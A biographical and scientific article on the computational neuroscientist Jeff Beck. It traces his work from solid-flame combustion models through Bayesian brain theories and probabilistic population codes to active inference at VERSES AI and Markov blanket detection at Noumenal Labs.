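# Jeff Beck: A Professional Biography, from Bayesian Neuroscience to VERSES AI and Noumenal Labs

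## Training in mathematics and the turn to neuroscience

Jeffrey M. Beck, usually called Jeff Beck, is a mathematician who became a computational neuroscientist. He is not the rock guitarist of the same name, nor the farmer who writes about consciousness. Computational neuroscience uses mathematical models to study how nervous systems process information, and most of Beck's work in it concerns how a brain could represent uncertainty and reason with it.

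Beck earned his doctorate at Northwestern University in Illinois. He then joined Alexandre Pouget's group at the University of Rochester, where he worked on probabilistic population codes, a proposal for how a population of neurons could encode a whole probability distribution and not just a best guess. He later held a post in neurobiology at Duke University. More recently he has worked in industry. At VERSES AI he worked on active inference, a framework associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and he then worked with Maxwell Ramstead and others at Noumenal Labs.

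### Solid flames

In *Bayesian Brain, Scientific Method, and Models*, a Machine Learning Street Talk interview of 31 December 2025, Beck said that his doctorate was in mathematics. He studied pattern formation and complex systems, particularly combustion synthesis, which he explained as burning things that never enter the gaseous phase. The year of the degree, his adviser and his first degree remain unconfirmed. Two papers he wrote with V. A. Volpert in 2003 give an approximate date for the research, but co-authorship does not establish that Volpert was his adviser.

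In combustion synthesis, a chemist mixes powders such as titanium and carbon and ignites the mixture at one end. The reaction releases enough heat to ignite the neighbouring material, so a hot front travels through the sample and leaves a solid product. Researchers call this a solid flame. *The Solid Flame Phenomenon* (2018) dates the first report to fifty years earlier.

In ordinary video, the front often looks flat and appears to move at a constant speed. Mukasyan and Rogachev (2008), in their review *Discrete reaction waves*, describe how a high-speed camera and microscope show an irregular front that jumps forward, pauses and jumps again. With particles about 10 micrometres across and a front moving at about a centimetre per second, the flame passes each particle in about a millisecond.

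This leaves two ways to model the powder. The classical approach treats it as a smooth, continuous material, in which a fixed temperature profile moves at constant speed. The alternative treats it as a collection of separate heat sources. According to Mukasyan and Rogachev, the choice depends on how long a particle takes to react compared with how long heat takes to travel from one particle to the next. If the reaction is slow by comparison, many particles burn at once and the continuous model works. If the reaction is fast, each particle burns like a small explosion, followed by a pause while its heat spreads to its neighbours. Finer powder does not necessarily make the process smoother, because particle size is not itself the criterion.

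Beck and Volpert worked between these two descriptions in *Nonlinear dynamics in a simple model of solid flame microstructure* (2003), published in *Physica D*. By Mukasyan and Rogachev's account, the model places combustible particles on a regular lattice, such as a hexagonal one, and heat spreads uniformly through the space between them. Each particle burns once its temperature reaches a set threshold. The flame is therefore a sequence of ignitions, each of which warms the particles ahead toward their own threshold.

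These rules are simple, but the flame can behave in complicated ways. Beck and Volpert found period doubling close to the boundary between steady and unsteady burning. In a steady flame, the same cycle of heating and ignition repeats at a fixed interval. After a period doubling, the pattern repeats only every second cycle, for example with a long wait followed by a short one. Further doublings give patterns that repeat every four cycles, then every eight. In many systems this leads to chaos, where the sequence never repeats even though the equations contain nothing random. Beck and Volpert also published a two-dimensional version of the model in 2003.

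The model produces an oscillating temperature profile, with peaks above the temperature the mixture would reach if it burned without losing heat, and experimenters have recorded similar peaks. Mukasyan and Rogachev caution that this similarity does not prove that combustion in real powders is discrete, because only numerical agreement could do so, and most models of the time offered too few numbers to compare.

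Later work suggests that the period doubling is not just an artifact of the threshold rule. In *The Influence of Spatial Discreteness on the Thermo-Diffusive Instability of Flame Propagation*, Mi, Higgins and colleagues (2015) simulated a flame crossing alternate layers of fuel and inert material, using either an on/off ignition rule or a reaction rate that rises smoothly with temperature. With the smooth rate and a reaction sensitive enough to temperature, the flame pulsed regularly even in a uniform medium, and concentrating the same fuel into layers could cause period doubling and chaos. With the on/off rule, the flame burned steadily, but they tested only one threshold, 40% of the way from the starting temperature to the final one. In a related chain model that Mukasyan and Rogachev review, the flame begins to burn unsteadily at a threshold of about 56% and cannot propagate above 60%.

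There is a family resemblance between this work and neuroscience. Neurons also stay quiet below a threshold, then fire and push their neighbours towards firing. But the resemblance does not explain Beck's change of field, and his own explanation of how he came to think about brains as he does has nothing to do with combustion. (A burning fuse does reappear in his later work, as a simulation from his period at VERSES AI.)

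### Bayes' rule and a talk on the Dirichlet process

The idea that Beck credits is Bayesian inference: updating the probability of a hypothesis by combining what one believed before with how well the hypothesis predicts new data. Bayes' rule states it exactly. For a hypothesis h and data d,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d).

P(h) is the prior, the belief in the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(h | d) is the posterior, the belief in the hypothesis after seeing the data. P(d) is the overall probability of the data, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to one.

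Applying the rule requires a generative model, a probabilistic account of how hidden causes produce the data. These hidden causes are called latent variables, and they are inferred rather than observed. In the interview, Beck gave momentum as an example. Each frame of a film of a moving ball shows the ball's position but not its momentum. Physicists include momentum because knowing it along with the position lets them predict the next moment without using the rest of the past. Beck declined to say whether the universe really works that way or physicists just found a convenient variable.

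His enthusiasm for the approach goes back to a talk on the Dirichlet process that the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani gave many years before the interview. The Dirichlet process is a prior for sorting data into groups without knowing in advance how many there are. Statisticians often explain it by describing a Chinese restaurant. Each new customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with probability proportional to a fixed number, α.

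Suppose that α is 1 and that nine observations already sit in two groups, one of six and one of three. The prior probabilities for the tenth observation are 0.6 for the larger group, 0.3 for the smaller one and 0.1 for a new group. Suppose also that this observation fits both existing groups poorly, with a likelihood of 0.01 under the larger group, 0.02 under the smaller and 0.1 under a new one. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.006, 0.006 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum gives posterior probabilities of about 0.27, 0.27 and 0.45, so the new group goes from least likely to most likely.

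Beck recognised this as the way science works. A scientist collects data, compares new data with the old, groups what is similar enough, and builds and tests theories as she goes. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that the Bayesian approach is "the only right way to think about how the world works".

The Dirichlet process supports only part of this strong claim. It can add a group that nobody expected, which many statistical methods can't do. But someone still has to decide beforehand what a group is and how it generates data. A scientist who invents a new kind of explanation changes the generative model itself, and nobody can apply Bayes' rule to a hypothesis until someone has written it down.

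### Why he came to think the brain is Bayesian

The Bayesian brain hypothesis holds that brains represent uncertainty and compute approximately as Bayes' rule prescribes. Ghahramani's talk bears on a different claim, that people ought to reason by Bayes' rule. Beck based his view of brains on "behavioral experiments done by other people", which studied cue combination.

In such an experiment a person receives two pieces of information about the same thing, one more reliable than the other. She might see where an object is and also hear it. A worked case shows what Bayes' rule requires of her. Say that vision and hearing each supply an estimate of a position, with errors that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve:

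| | Estimate | Variance | Precision (1/variance) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 10 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Vision | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Combined | 12.4 | 0.8 | 1.25 | |

If the two errors are independent and no position was more likely than another beforehand, the posterior is proportional to the product of the two likelihoods. Multiplying two Gaussians gives another Gaussian, whose precision is the sum of the two precisions, 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so its variance is 0.8. Each cue's weight is its share of the total precision, so the combined estimate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 13 = 12.4.

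The combined estimate is more certain than either cue alone, but this depends on using the right weights. A plain average of the two estimates would be 11.5 with a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using vision alone. The right weights also change with the circumstances. If fog raises the variance of vision from 1 to 16 and nothing else changes, hearing should get a weight of 0.8, and the best estimate drops from 12.4 to 10.6.

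*Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks (2002), reports the classic test, which used vision and touch. Participants judged which of two ridges was taller. They saw each ridge as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it between finger and thumb through devices that pushed back as a solid object would. Because the ridges were simulated, Ernst and Banks could make the seen height differ slightly from the felt height. They could also make vision less reliable by scattering the dots in depth.

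They first measured how finely each participant could discriminate heights by sight alone, at several levels of visual noise, and by touch alone. From these measurements they calculated the variance of each sense and predicted, before looking at any combined judgements, how much weight each sense should get and how precise the combined judgement should be. The results matched the predictions well. The judged height stayed close to what participants saw when the display was clear, and moved towards what they felt as the noise increased. Participants also discriminated more finely with both senses than with either one, by about the predicted amount.

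This design is strong because the formula could not be adjusted afterwards. It also helps explain a qualification in Beck's interview. He said that people in these experiments are only "relatively optimal" because some information is lost between the computer screen and the brain. Ernst and Banks started from each participant's own performance with a single sense. Their result therefore means that people combine well the information their senses deliver, but it does not measure how much information is lost before that point.

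Beck finds it compelling that people weight sight and sound appropriately even though the reliability of each can change from one trial to the next, and they do not know in advance which will be the better guide. A fixed habit of trusting one's eyes could not produce this behaviour. When someone suggested that people are so efficient that Bayesian analysis must be the explanation, he answered that the case was more precise than that.

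A brain might still appear to combine cues optimally without representing probabilities. For instance, it could learn to rely less on vision whenever an image looks blurred, without ever computing a variance. Cue-combination data cannot easily rule out such shortcuts, and Beck's own wording allows for them, since he says the system behaves "as if" it had combined the cues optimally. To go further, researchers have to study what the neurons are doing, which Beck said was his main interest all along.

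Neurons make the problem harder because their responses vary. When an experimenter repeatedly shows an animal the same image, a given neuron in the visual cortex fires a different number of spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal) each time. As a rough rule, the variance of the count is about as large as its average, so a neuron that averages ten spikes may well produce six on one showing and fourteen on the next. To weight two cues correctly, the brain needs an estimate from each and a measure of that estimate's reliability on every trial. In the example above, a network of such neurons would have to compute 12.4 and the variance of 0.8 from these varying spike counts, and then change its weights when the fog comes down.

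## Rochester and Duke: how neurons could compute with probabilities

Beck took up this problem in Alexandre Pouget's group at the University of Rochester. The James S. McDonnell Foundation's summary of a six-year grant to Pouget, *Neural basis of Bayesian inference and decision making*, sets out the group's plan for solving it. Beck's two other close collaborators were Wei Ji Ma, who shared first authorship with him on the group's main proposal, published in 2006, and Peter Latham of the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London, who co-wrote that paper and most of those that followed.

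Beck had moved from Rochester to Duke University in North Carolina by the middle of 2014, judging by the affiliations listed for him. *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* (Beck, Ma and colleagues, 2012) lists him at Rochester. *Information-limiting correlations* (Moreno-Bote, Beck and colleagues, 2014) also lists him there, in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, though papers often keep the address where the work began. In June 2014 the journal *PLoS Computational Biology* named him, at Duke, as the editor of *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* (Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert, 2014). Pouget's 2014 talk, also titled *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, lists him at Duke too. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024), on which Beck is an equal co-author, gives his address as Duke's Department of Neurobiology. None of these sources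 gives his job title, and a post at the Gatsby Unit remains unconfirmed.

### Adding spikes to multiply probabilities

The 2006 paper, *Bayesian inference with probabilistic population codes*, appeared in *Nature Neuroscience*. It starts from a population of neurons that each fire most for one position of an object and less for positions further away. A neuron's tuning curve gives its average spike count for each position s. On any one trial the actual counts, r₁, r₂ and so on, scatter around these averages. If the scatter is Poisson-like, with a variance roughly proportional to the average, then the probability of the whole pattern of counts r depends on s as

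p(r | s) ∝ exp(h(s)·r).

The expression h(s)·r multiplies each neuron's count by a number, hᵢ(s), and adds up the products. For independent Poisson neurons that cover all positions evenly, hᵢ(s) is the logarithm of the tuning curve. If all positions were equally likely beforehand, the same expression gives the posterior. A single pattern of spikes therefore specifies a whole distribution over positions.

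Now suppose that one population responds to sight and another, with the same tuning, to sound. Bayes' rule requires multiplying the two distributions:

exp(h(s)·r₁) × exp(h(s)·r₂) = exp(h(s)·(r₁ + r₂)).

So a third population can represent the product if each of its neurons adds up the spikes of its counterparts in the first two.

In the earlier example of sight and sound, if the tuning curves are Gaussian with a variance of 160, the posterior is also Gaussian. Its mean is the average of the neurons' preferred positions, weighted by their spike counts, and its variance is 160 divided by the total number of spikes.

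| | Total spikes | Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Vision, clear day | 160 | 13 | 1 |
| Sum, clear day | 200 | 12.4 | 0.8 |
| Vision, fog | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Sum, fog | 50 | 10.6 | 3.2 |

These are the same answers that Bayes' rule gave before, and the network didn't need new connections when the fog came down. Total activity indicates certainty. Fog reduces the number of visual spikes, so vision contributes less to the sum.

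The scheme works only if fog scales down the activity of the whole visual population without changing the shape of the tuning curves. Otherwise, h(s) would change with the weather and simple addition would give the wrong answer. The 2006 paper shows that the scheme also works for correlated neurons, and that populations with different tuning curves can be combined with fixed weights.

Echeveste and Lengyel (2018), in *The Redemption of Noise*, call this an elegant theory in which neural variability is a vital part of the code rather than a nuisance. The grant summary makes a stronger claim, that neurons are variable *because* they encode probability distributions. It compares a neuron to someone who estimates a coin's bias from 100 tosses and gets 55 heads the first time and 47 the next. The mathematics shows only that Poisson-like variability suits this code. The variability could have some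 other cause, and the brain may or may not make use of it.

Spike counts in this code behave like logarithms of probabilities, so adding them multiplies the probabilities. But the brain also has to add probabilities. To judge whether an object is on the left, whatever the object is, it has to add the probability of a car on the left to the probability of a bus on the left, and so on. This is called marginalisation, and Haefner and colleagues note that it requires nonlinear operations in such a code. In a 2011 paper, Beck, Latham and Pouget proposed divisive normalisation, in which the activity of a pool of neurons divides the response of each one. Neuroscientists already knew this operation from many parts of the brain.

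### Evidence that arrives over time

The same addition works for evidence from successive moments. Beck, Ma and colleagues developed this idea in *Probabilistic population codes for Bayesian decision making* (*Neuron*, 2008). Their co-authors included Michael Shadlen, whose laboratory had recorded neural activity in monkeys deciding which way dots were moving. The monkey watches a cloud of dots in which some move together and the rest move at random, and it reports the common direction by moving its eyes. The laboratory recorded from the lateral intraparietal area, where activity builds up before an eye movement.

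In the model, neurons in this area add up the spikes they receive from neurons that respond to motion. Strong motion produces more spikes than weak motion, so it counts for more in the total, and the network doesn't need a separate estimate of how reliable each moment was. For Poisson-like input, this addition loses no information. A second stage then selects the most likely direction.

This predicts that activity in the lateral intraparietal area should encode a probability distribution over directions on every trial, and that the distribution should predict how well the animal performs. The recordings were consistent with this, which is encouraging but not decisive, since activity that builds up towards a choice would carry some information about accuracy under many theories. A researcher can read a sensible distribution out of these neurons, but the result does not show that the rest of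 the monkey's brain reads them in the same way.

### Wrong calculations that look like noise

People and animals vary in how they respond to the same stimulus, which is odd if neurons can do Bayesian inference so easily. In *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, Beck and colleagues argued that in complex tasks, more of this variability comes from the brain doing the wrong calculation than from random noise inside it. Most models of the time blamed the noise, and performed perfectly without it.

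Their example is a politician who hires two polling companies. Company A asks 900 people each week and company B asks 100. The best estimate would weight A's figure by 0.9 and B's by 0.1, but the politician doesn't know the sample sizes and takes a plain average. If her true approval rating stays at 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for the best estimate and 2.6 for the plain average. Someone who saw only her weekly figures might blame the extra variation on careless arithmetic, even though she does the same calculation every week.

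They then simulated a network that combines sight and sound through probabilistic population codes, with output neurons whose firing varied randomly around the right average. With the correct connections, this randomness hardly mattered once the output population was large, because independent errors average out. When the connections gave too much weight to the less reliable sense, the variance of the network's estimates stayed well above the minimum possible, and adding neurons did not help.

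In another of their simulations, a wrong calculation only amplified noise that was already there. A detector looked for stripes of half the correct width in a slightly noisy image, and its responses had 54 times the standard deviation of the best detector's. Without the noise, each detector would have given the same response every time. One might object that wrong calculations never do more than amplify noise, but Beck and colleagues use handwritten digits to show that errors don't require internal noise. A program that approximates the many possible rotations of a 2 by a simple straight-line rule will mistake some perfectly clean 2s for 3s. But the program would make the same mistake each time it saw the same 2, so the example explains errors that vary from image to image better than it explains different responses to one image.

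A brain would use the wrong calculation because, for most real problems, the right one is too hard to compute. For example, mammals have about a thousand types of smell receptor and can recognise tens of thousands of odours. Odours add together in a simple way, so the generative model is easy to write down. Working backwards from the receptors to the odours is much harder, because 20 possible odours can be present or absent in about a million combinations, and 40 in about a trillion. Beck, Agnieszka Grabska-Barwińska, Pouget and Latham looked for approximations that a smell circuit could use to separate a mixture. With Ralf Haefner's group at Rochester, Beck used approximate inference to explain a confirmation bias in perception, in which people give early evidence too much weight because their expectations feed back into what they sense and get counted again. His work with John Pearson at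 Duke was instead about inferring, from recordings of neurons, which features of a complex stimulus the neurons respond to.

The 2012 argument also gives a reason for the eye's poor optics. If approximate inference already loses most of the information, a better lens would add little. The paper compared human vision with image-recognition software, which at the time did far worse than people because its algorithms were poor, even though cameras had better optics than the eye. The software has since improved enormously, mainly through better algorithms, which fits the argument.

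Later experiments on people support part of Beck's argument. The Drugowitsch Lab (2016) reported a study by Valentin Wyart, Jan Drugowitsch and colleagues that traced most of the variability in people's choices to the inference itself, as Beck expected, rather than to noisy senses or randomness in choosing an action. The study doesn't settle whether the inference is consistently wrong or is itself noisy. Acerbi and colleagues found signs of noisy inference. Their best account of people's responses combined noisy estimates of the prior with a decision process that varied as if the posterior itself were noisy. Beck and colleagues proposed a sharper test, in which people judge the speed of moving dots and of moving striped patches that carry equal information. People should be less certain about the dots if the visual system is better suited to stripes, but the type of stimulus should make no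 difference if internal noise is the cause.

### Does a larger population always know more?

The simulated network could average out its random firing because each neuron's errors were independent. Real neurons share some of their errors. In 2014, Moreno-Bote and colleagues showed that only one pattern of shared errors, which they called differential correlations, limits the information in a large population. This disproved what many neuroscientists had assumed for years, that reducing shared errors would always increase the information in a population.

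Suppose that on one trial, noise in the eye makes a line at 45 degrees look like a line at 46. Every neuron further along then responds as it would to a real line at 46 degrees, so they all share the same error. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains that the cortex should contain such errors because it receives its input from a smaller population of neurons and inherits their noise. This noise looks exactly like the signal, so averaging over more cortical neurons can't remove it.

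The size of the effect follows from a short formula. Let I₀ be the information that the population would carry without differential correlations, measured as linear Fisher information, which is the precision of the best estimate that a weighted sum of the neurons' activity can give. Let ε be the variance of the differential correlations. The information that remains is

I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀), or equivalently 1/I = 1/I₀ + ε.

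In the second form, the variance of the best estimate is the sum of 1/I₀, which shrinks as neurons are added, and ε, which doesn't. With ε = 0.05, an I₀ of 100 gives an I of 16.7. Raising I₀ tenfold, to 1,000, gives only 19.6, and I can't exceed 20 however many neurons are added.

Differential correlations are hard to find because they are likely to be tiny and hidden by larger shared errors that don't limit information in the same way. Experimenters therefore look for the limit these correlations would place on information as more neurons are added. Kafashan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the primary visual cortex of awake mice watching moving stripes. They reported that information grew with population size as the theory predicts.

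Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki disagreed in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (September 2026). They analysed recordings from five mice that were shown stripes at angles between 43 and 47 degrees, with between 17,631 and 21,469 neurons recorded in the same area of each mouse. They measured how the size of each component of the shared noise, and its alignment with the signal, changed as they sampled more neurons. The largest components aligned with the signal, but not closely enough to limit how much information the population could carry. In one mouse, the fitted trend implied that information grows roughly as the square root of the number of neurons, so that doubling the population would raise it by about 43%.

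This result seriously challenges the claim that differential correlations limit information in the mouse visual cortex. It challenges the mathematics less, because Moosavi and colleagues also prove that any correlations that limit information in a randomly sampled population must be differential. Their result is also an extrapolation from the neurons recorded. The visual cortex cannot have more information about the image than the retina supplies, a limit they acknowledge but leave out of their theory. Information must therefore level off at some point as neurons are added, but we don't yet know whether a real visual cortex has enough neurons to come near that point.

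### The case for sampling

In 2013 Pouget, Beck, Ma and Latham reviewed the field in *Probabilistic brains: knowns and unknowns*. They thought the evidence that brains represent probabilities was strong, but conceded that theories of how neurons do so had been applied only to very simple tasks. Neural sampling was a well-developed rival theory.

On this view, neural activity at any moment represents one possible state of the world, drawn at random in proportion to its posterior probability. In the example of sight and sound, the activity might represent a position of 12.1, then 13.4, then 11.8. Over time the values would average 12.4 with a variance of 0.8. Greater uncertainty therefore makes activity more variable, whereas in a probabilistic population code it reduces activity. Sampling makes marginalisation easy, because a circuit that only needs an object's position can ignore everything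 else in each sample. But it takes time, because a few samples give a poor estimate of the distribution.

Haefner and colleagues brought together supporters of these two theories and of a third, called distributed distributional codes. In the third, a neuron's firing rate is its average response over all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. A neuron that fires 20 spikes for an object at position 12 and 10 for one at position 13 would fire 15 if the two positions were equally likely.

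The three theories are hard to tell apart by experiment, because their predictions can depend on what the neurons are assumed to represent. In the primary visual cortex, raising the contrast of a striped image makes its angle more certain. Neurons' tuning curves then mostly grow taller and keep their shape, as a probabilistic population code requires. If the neurons were sampling possible angles, the curves should become narrower instead. The result seemed to refute sampling, but that conclusion assumes that the neurons represent the angle, which is the quantity the experimenter chose to vary. If they represent the presence or strength of small patches of the image, sampling also predicts taller curves of about the same shape. Shivkumar and colleagues showed in 2018 that a sampling model of this kind looks like a probabilistic population code when read as a code for angle.

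Sampling's supporters face the same difficulty. Ujfalussy and Orbán compared all three theories in the hippocampus, where activity within each cycle of a brain rhythm appears to trace an animal's future path, which becomes more uncertain the further ahead it goes. Their results favoured sampling, but the comparison assumes that the neurons represent the animal's location, and there is ample evidence that they represent more than that.

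This defence makes every theory hard to test, because hardly any recording can count against a theory if the theorist can choose what the neurons represent after seeing the data. Haefner and colleagues therefore ask theorists to specify in advance which latent variables the probabilities concern, what generative model the brain uses, which aspect of neural activity carries the information, and how that activity maps onto the posterior.

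The 2024 paper also requires that neural activity feed into later computations that follow the rules of probability before it counts as a probabilistic representation. Containing probabilistic information is not enough, since even the retina does that, and an outside observer could apply Bayes' rule to its activity. Beck's 2008 recordings meet the information requirement much better than the computation requirement. The paper also allows that there may be no single answer, because a brain could learn to handle uncertainty in different ways for different tasks.

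## VERSES AI, active inference and the founding of Noumenal Labs

In industry, Beck turned from studying how neurons might approximate Bayesian inference to studying how software could do it. He worked first at VERSES AI, which CDO Magazine's *Karl Friston joins VERSES as Chief Scientist* (2023) describes as a cognitive computing company. Friston, of University College London, originated active inference, on which VERSES bases its research. The exact date of Friston's appointment is unconfirmed. CDO Magazine called the announcement recent on a page last updated on 10 July 2023, but the VERSES Research Lab already listed him as a member in November 2022.

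That list does not include Beck. An undated caption to a video of him debating the theory with Friston, on VERSES's *Active Inference* page, calls him "ML Lead" (machine learning lead). VERSES's *The Myth of Pure Intelligence* gives Christopher Buckley the same title. The dates on which Beck joined and left the company are unconfirmed.

### The free energy principle

Friston's free energy principle provides a mathematical way to describe a persisting system as if it modelled its surroundings. A living cell, for example, keeps its temperature and chemistry within narrow limits, so an observer can describe it as if it had a generative model in which those conditions are likely, and as if it acted to avoid conditions the model makes unlikely.

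The surprise of some data y under a model is −ln p(y), which is large when the data are improbable. Computing it exactly means adding up the probabilities of every hidden cause that could have produced the data, and there are usually far too many. Free energy is a substitute that a system can compute from an approximate belief q(x) about the hidden causes x:

F = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x, y)] = −ln p(y) + KL[q(x) ‖ p(x | y)].

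The last term measures how far the belief is from the true posterior. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Variational inference adjusts q to make F as small as possible. It uses the closest member of a simpler family of distributions to approximate a posterior that is too hard to compute.

Suppose a woman comes home thinking there is a 20% chance that her brother is in. She hears a noise, which has a probability of 0.6 if he is there and 0.1 if he isn't. The overall probability of the noise is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, so its surprise is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. If she ignores the noise and keeps her old belief, her free energy is 1.94. If she updates to the correct posterior, a 60% chance that he is in, it falls to 1.61, which is as low as changing her belief can make it.

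She could still act to change what she observes next. Active inference is a framework built on the free energy principle in which perception and action both serve to fit a generative model. Goals enter the model as expectations. An agent that expects a body temperature of 37 degrees will put on a coat when it gets cold, because the coat brings its sensations back towards what the model predicts. The agent plans by comparing the free energy it expects from each course of action, which favours actions that yield useful information as well as those that lead to preferred outcomes.

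All this requires a line between the agent and its surroundings, and the theory draws it with a Markov blanket, the set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. If s stands for the outside, b for the blanket and z for the inside, then

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) × p(z | b).

For a cell, the blanket would be roughly its membrane. Someone who knew everything that happened at the membrane would learn nothing more about the interior by studying the fluid outside.

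The principle is hard to test because it is so general. It can describe almost anything that persists, but predictions about what a particular brain or cell will do come from the generative model that a researcher chooses for it, not from the principle alone.

### "A lot of breadth"

Beck thinks that Friston is largely right about how widely the mathematics applies. In his December 2025 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, he said that Friston had deliberately written variations on the same paper for one field after another, from epidemiology to the social sciences, to show this. The result, he said, was "a lot of breadth, and not a lot of depth". Most active inference models still addressed toy problems, such as an agent moving around a grid, and the field had never really tried to solve a big, hard problem.

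He gave two reasons. Researchers had put their effort into persuading other fields to adopt the framework, and they had avoided hard problems because they wanted to be as Bayesian as possible and Bayesian inference is difficult to scale. Beck thought scaling had become easier over the previous eight years or so. His favourite new tool was the normalizing flow, a neural network that learns to map a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, onto a complicated one, such as the distribution of natural images. He also credited natural-gradient methods, which let a model take much larger steps as it learns. He thought active inference researchers had been slow to use such approximations.

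By then Beck had a commercial interest in this diagnosis, since his new company had promised to fill the gaps he described. But he had also worked in the field he was criticising, and one of his papers addresses the scaling problem directly.

*Gradient-free variational learning with conditional mixture networks* (Heins, Markovic and colleagues, 2024) presents a fast way to train a small Bayesian neural network. Beck and Buckley are co-senior authors. Beck's five co-authors list VERSES as an affiliation, but he lists only Duke's Department of Neurobiology, so the paper doesn't help to date his time at the company.

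Ordinary training finds a single best value for each weight in a neural network. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over each weight, which makes it possible to measure how uncertain its predictions are, but computing those distributions is usually slow. Heins and colleagues use a network of simple "experts" that each apply a straight-line rule to the input. Many of these rules together can approximate a curve. A gating layer selects the expert for each input, and a final layer turns that expert's output into probabilities for each class.

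The algorithm starts with random beliefs about the weights and uses them to estimate, for each training example, which expert was probably responsible and what that expert's output was. It then treats those estimates as data, updates its beliefs about the weights, and repeats both steps until the results settle. This is called variational Bayesian expectation maximisation. Each update has an exact formula, so the algorithm doesn't need the thousands of small steps of gradient descent. The gating and output layers would normally prevent this, because combining their probabilities with Gaussian beliefs about the weights doesn't produce another Gaussian. Heins and colleagues use an existing technique, Pólya-Gamma augmentation, which adds an extra variable for each example so that the formulas become Gaussian again.

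They compared this method, CAVI-CMN, with three other ways of training the same network. Gradient descent finds a single best set of weights. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) draws samples from the posterior, which is accurate but slow. Black-box variational inference (BBVI) approximates the posterior by following gradients. The scores below estimate how well each trained network would predict new examples. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

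| Dataset | Classes | CAVI-CMN | Gradient descent | NUTS | BBVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 2 | −0.1820 | −0.3599 | −0.1278 | −0.1739 |
| Breast cancer | 2 | −0.0504 | −0.3133 | −0.0324 | −0.0763 |
| Waveform | 3 | −0.2921 | −0.5759 | −0.3753 | −0.3618 |
| Vehicle silhouettes | 4 | −0.3281 | −0.7437 | −0.3767 | −0.4154 |
| Banknote | 2 | −0.0206 | −0.3133 | −0.0110 | −0.0382 |
| Sonar | 2 | −0.1544 | −0.3133 | −0.0306 | −0.0583 |
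| Iris | 3 | −0.0747 | −0.5514 | −0.0413 | −0.1544 |

CAVI-CMN, an approximate method, beat BBVI on five of the seven datasets and NUTS on two, and took much less time than either.

Its large lead over gradient descent is doubtful, though. Networks use a function called softmax to convert raw outputs into probabilities. If a program mistakenly applies softmax a second time, a correct prediction with a probability of 1 drops to 0.731 when there are two classes. The logarithm of 0.731 is −0.3133, and the corresponding values are −0.5514 for three classes and −0.7437 for four. Five of the seven gradient-descent scores match these values to four decimal places, which suggests that the scoring program applied softmax twice and that gradient descent did better than the table shows.

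The experiments were also small. The largest training set in the two synthetic tests had 3,840 examples, and the networks had two layers. Running time rose steeply as the experts' outputs gained dimensions, because the method stores and inverts a matrix of uncertainties for each example. Heins and colleagues suggest several simplifications that would reduce the running time, and they expect deeper networks and larger datasets to require processing the data in batches.

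### A new company

Noumenal Labs introduced itself on Bluesky on 20 January 2025 as a new company that was hiring. It planned to work on discovering physical laws in terms of objects and causes, and on systems that keep learning after deployment. The date fits Beck's recollection in December 2025 that the work had started "about a year or so ago".

The next month, Maxwell Ramstead, Candice Pattisapu, Jason Fox and Beck signed the company's founding statement of principles, *Noumenal Labs White Paper* (Ramstead, Pattisapu and colleagues, 2025), which lists all four at Noumenal. Ramstead, who had been director of research at VERSES, also gave an affiliation at University College London, and Beck kept his at Duke. Their job titles at Noumenal and a formal list of founders remain unconfirmed. Patrick Huembeli, who had helped to design hardware for probabilistic computing at Extropic, joined Noumenal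 in 2025 as a founding research engineer.

### What counts as a thing?

Beck and Ramstead's main paper from this period, *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), addresses a weakness in Friston's free energy principle. Most work on the principle assumes that the researcher already knows where a system's Markov blanket is. Beck and Ramstead set out to find it from data.

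They were responding to several critics, whose objections they summarise. Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), objected that an interesting system has many possible blankets, and that the modeller must make substantial decisions to choose one. Aguilera and colleagues, in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), questioned whether the conditions the theory requires hold beyond a narrow class of systems. Others pointed to flames and living things, which constantly exchange matter with their surroundings and so have no fixed set of parts that could serve as a boundary.

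Beck and Ramstead start from three coupled equations for the environment s, the boundary b and the interior z:

ds/dt = f_s(s, b) + η_s

db/dt = f_b(s, b, z) + η_b

dz/dt = f_z(b, z) + η_z

Each η is random noise, independent of the other two. Neither the interior nor the environment appears in the other's equation, so they can affect each other only through the boundary. Anyone who knows the boundary's whole history can therefore treat the two sides as separate systems, each driven by the same known force. Knowing only the boundary's present state generally isn't enough, because something that crossed it an hour ago may have changed both sides.

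Beck and Ramstead define an object's type by how its boundary behaves over time. Two objects whose boundaries behave the same way have the same effect on their environment, whatever is inside them. They compare this to reinforcement learning, where researchers treat two agents as equivalent if they respond to the same observations with the same actions.

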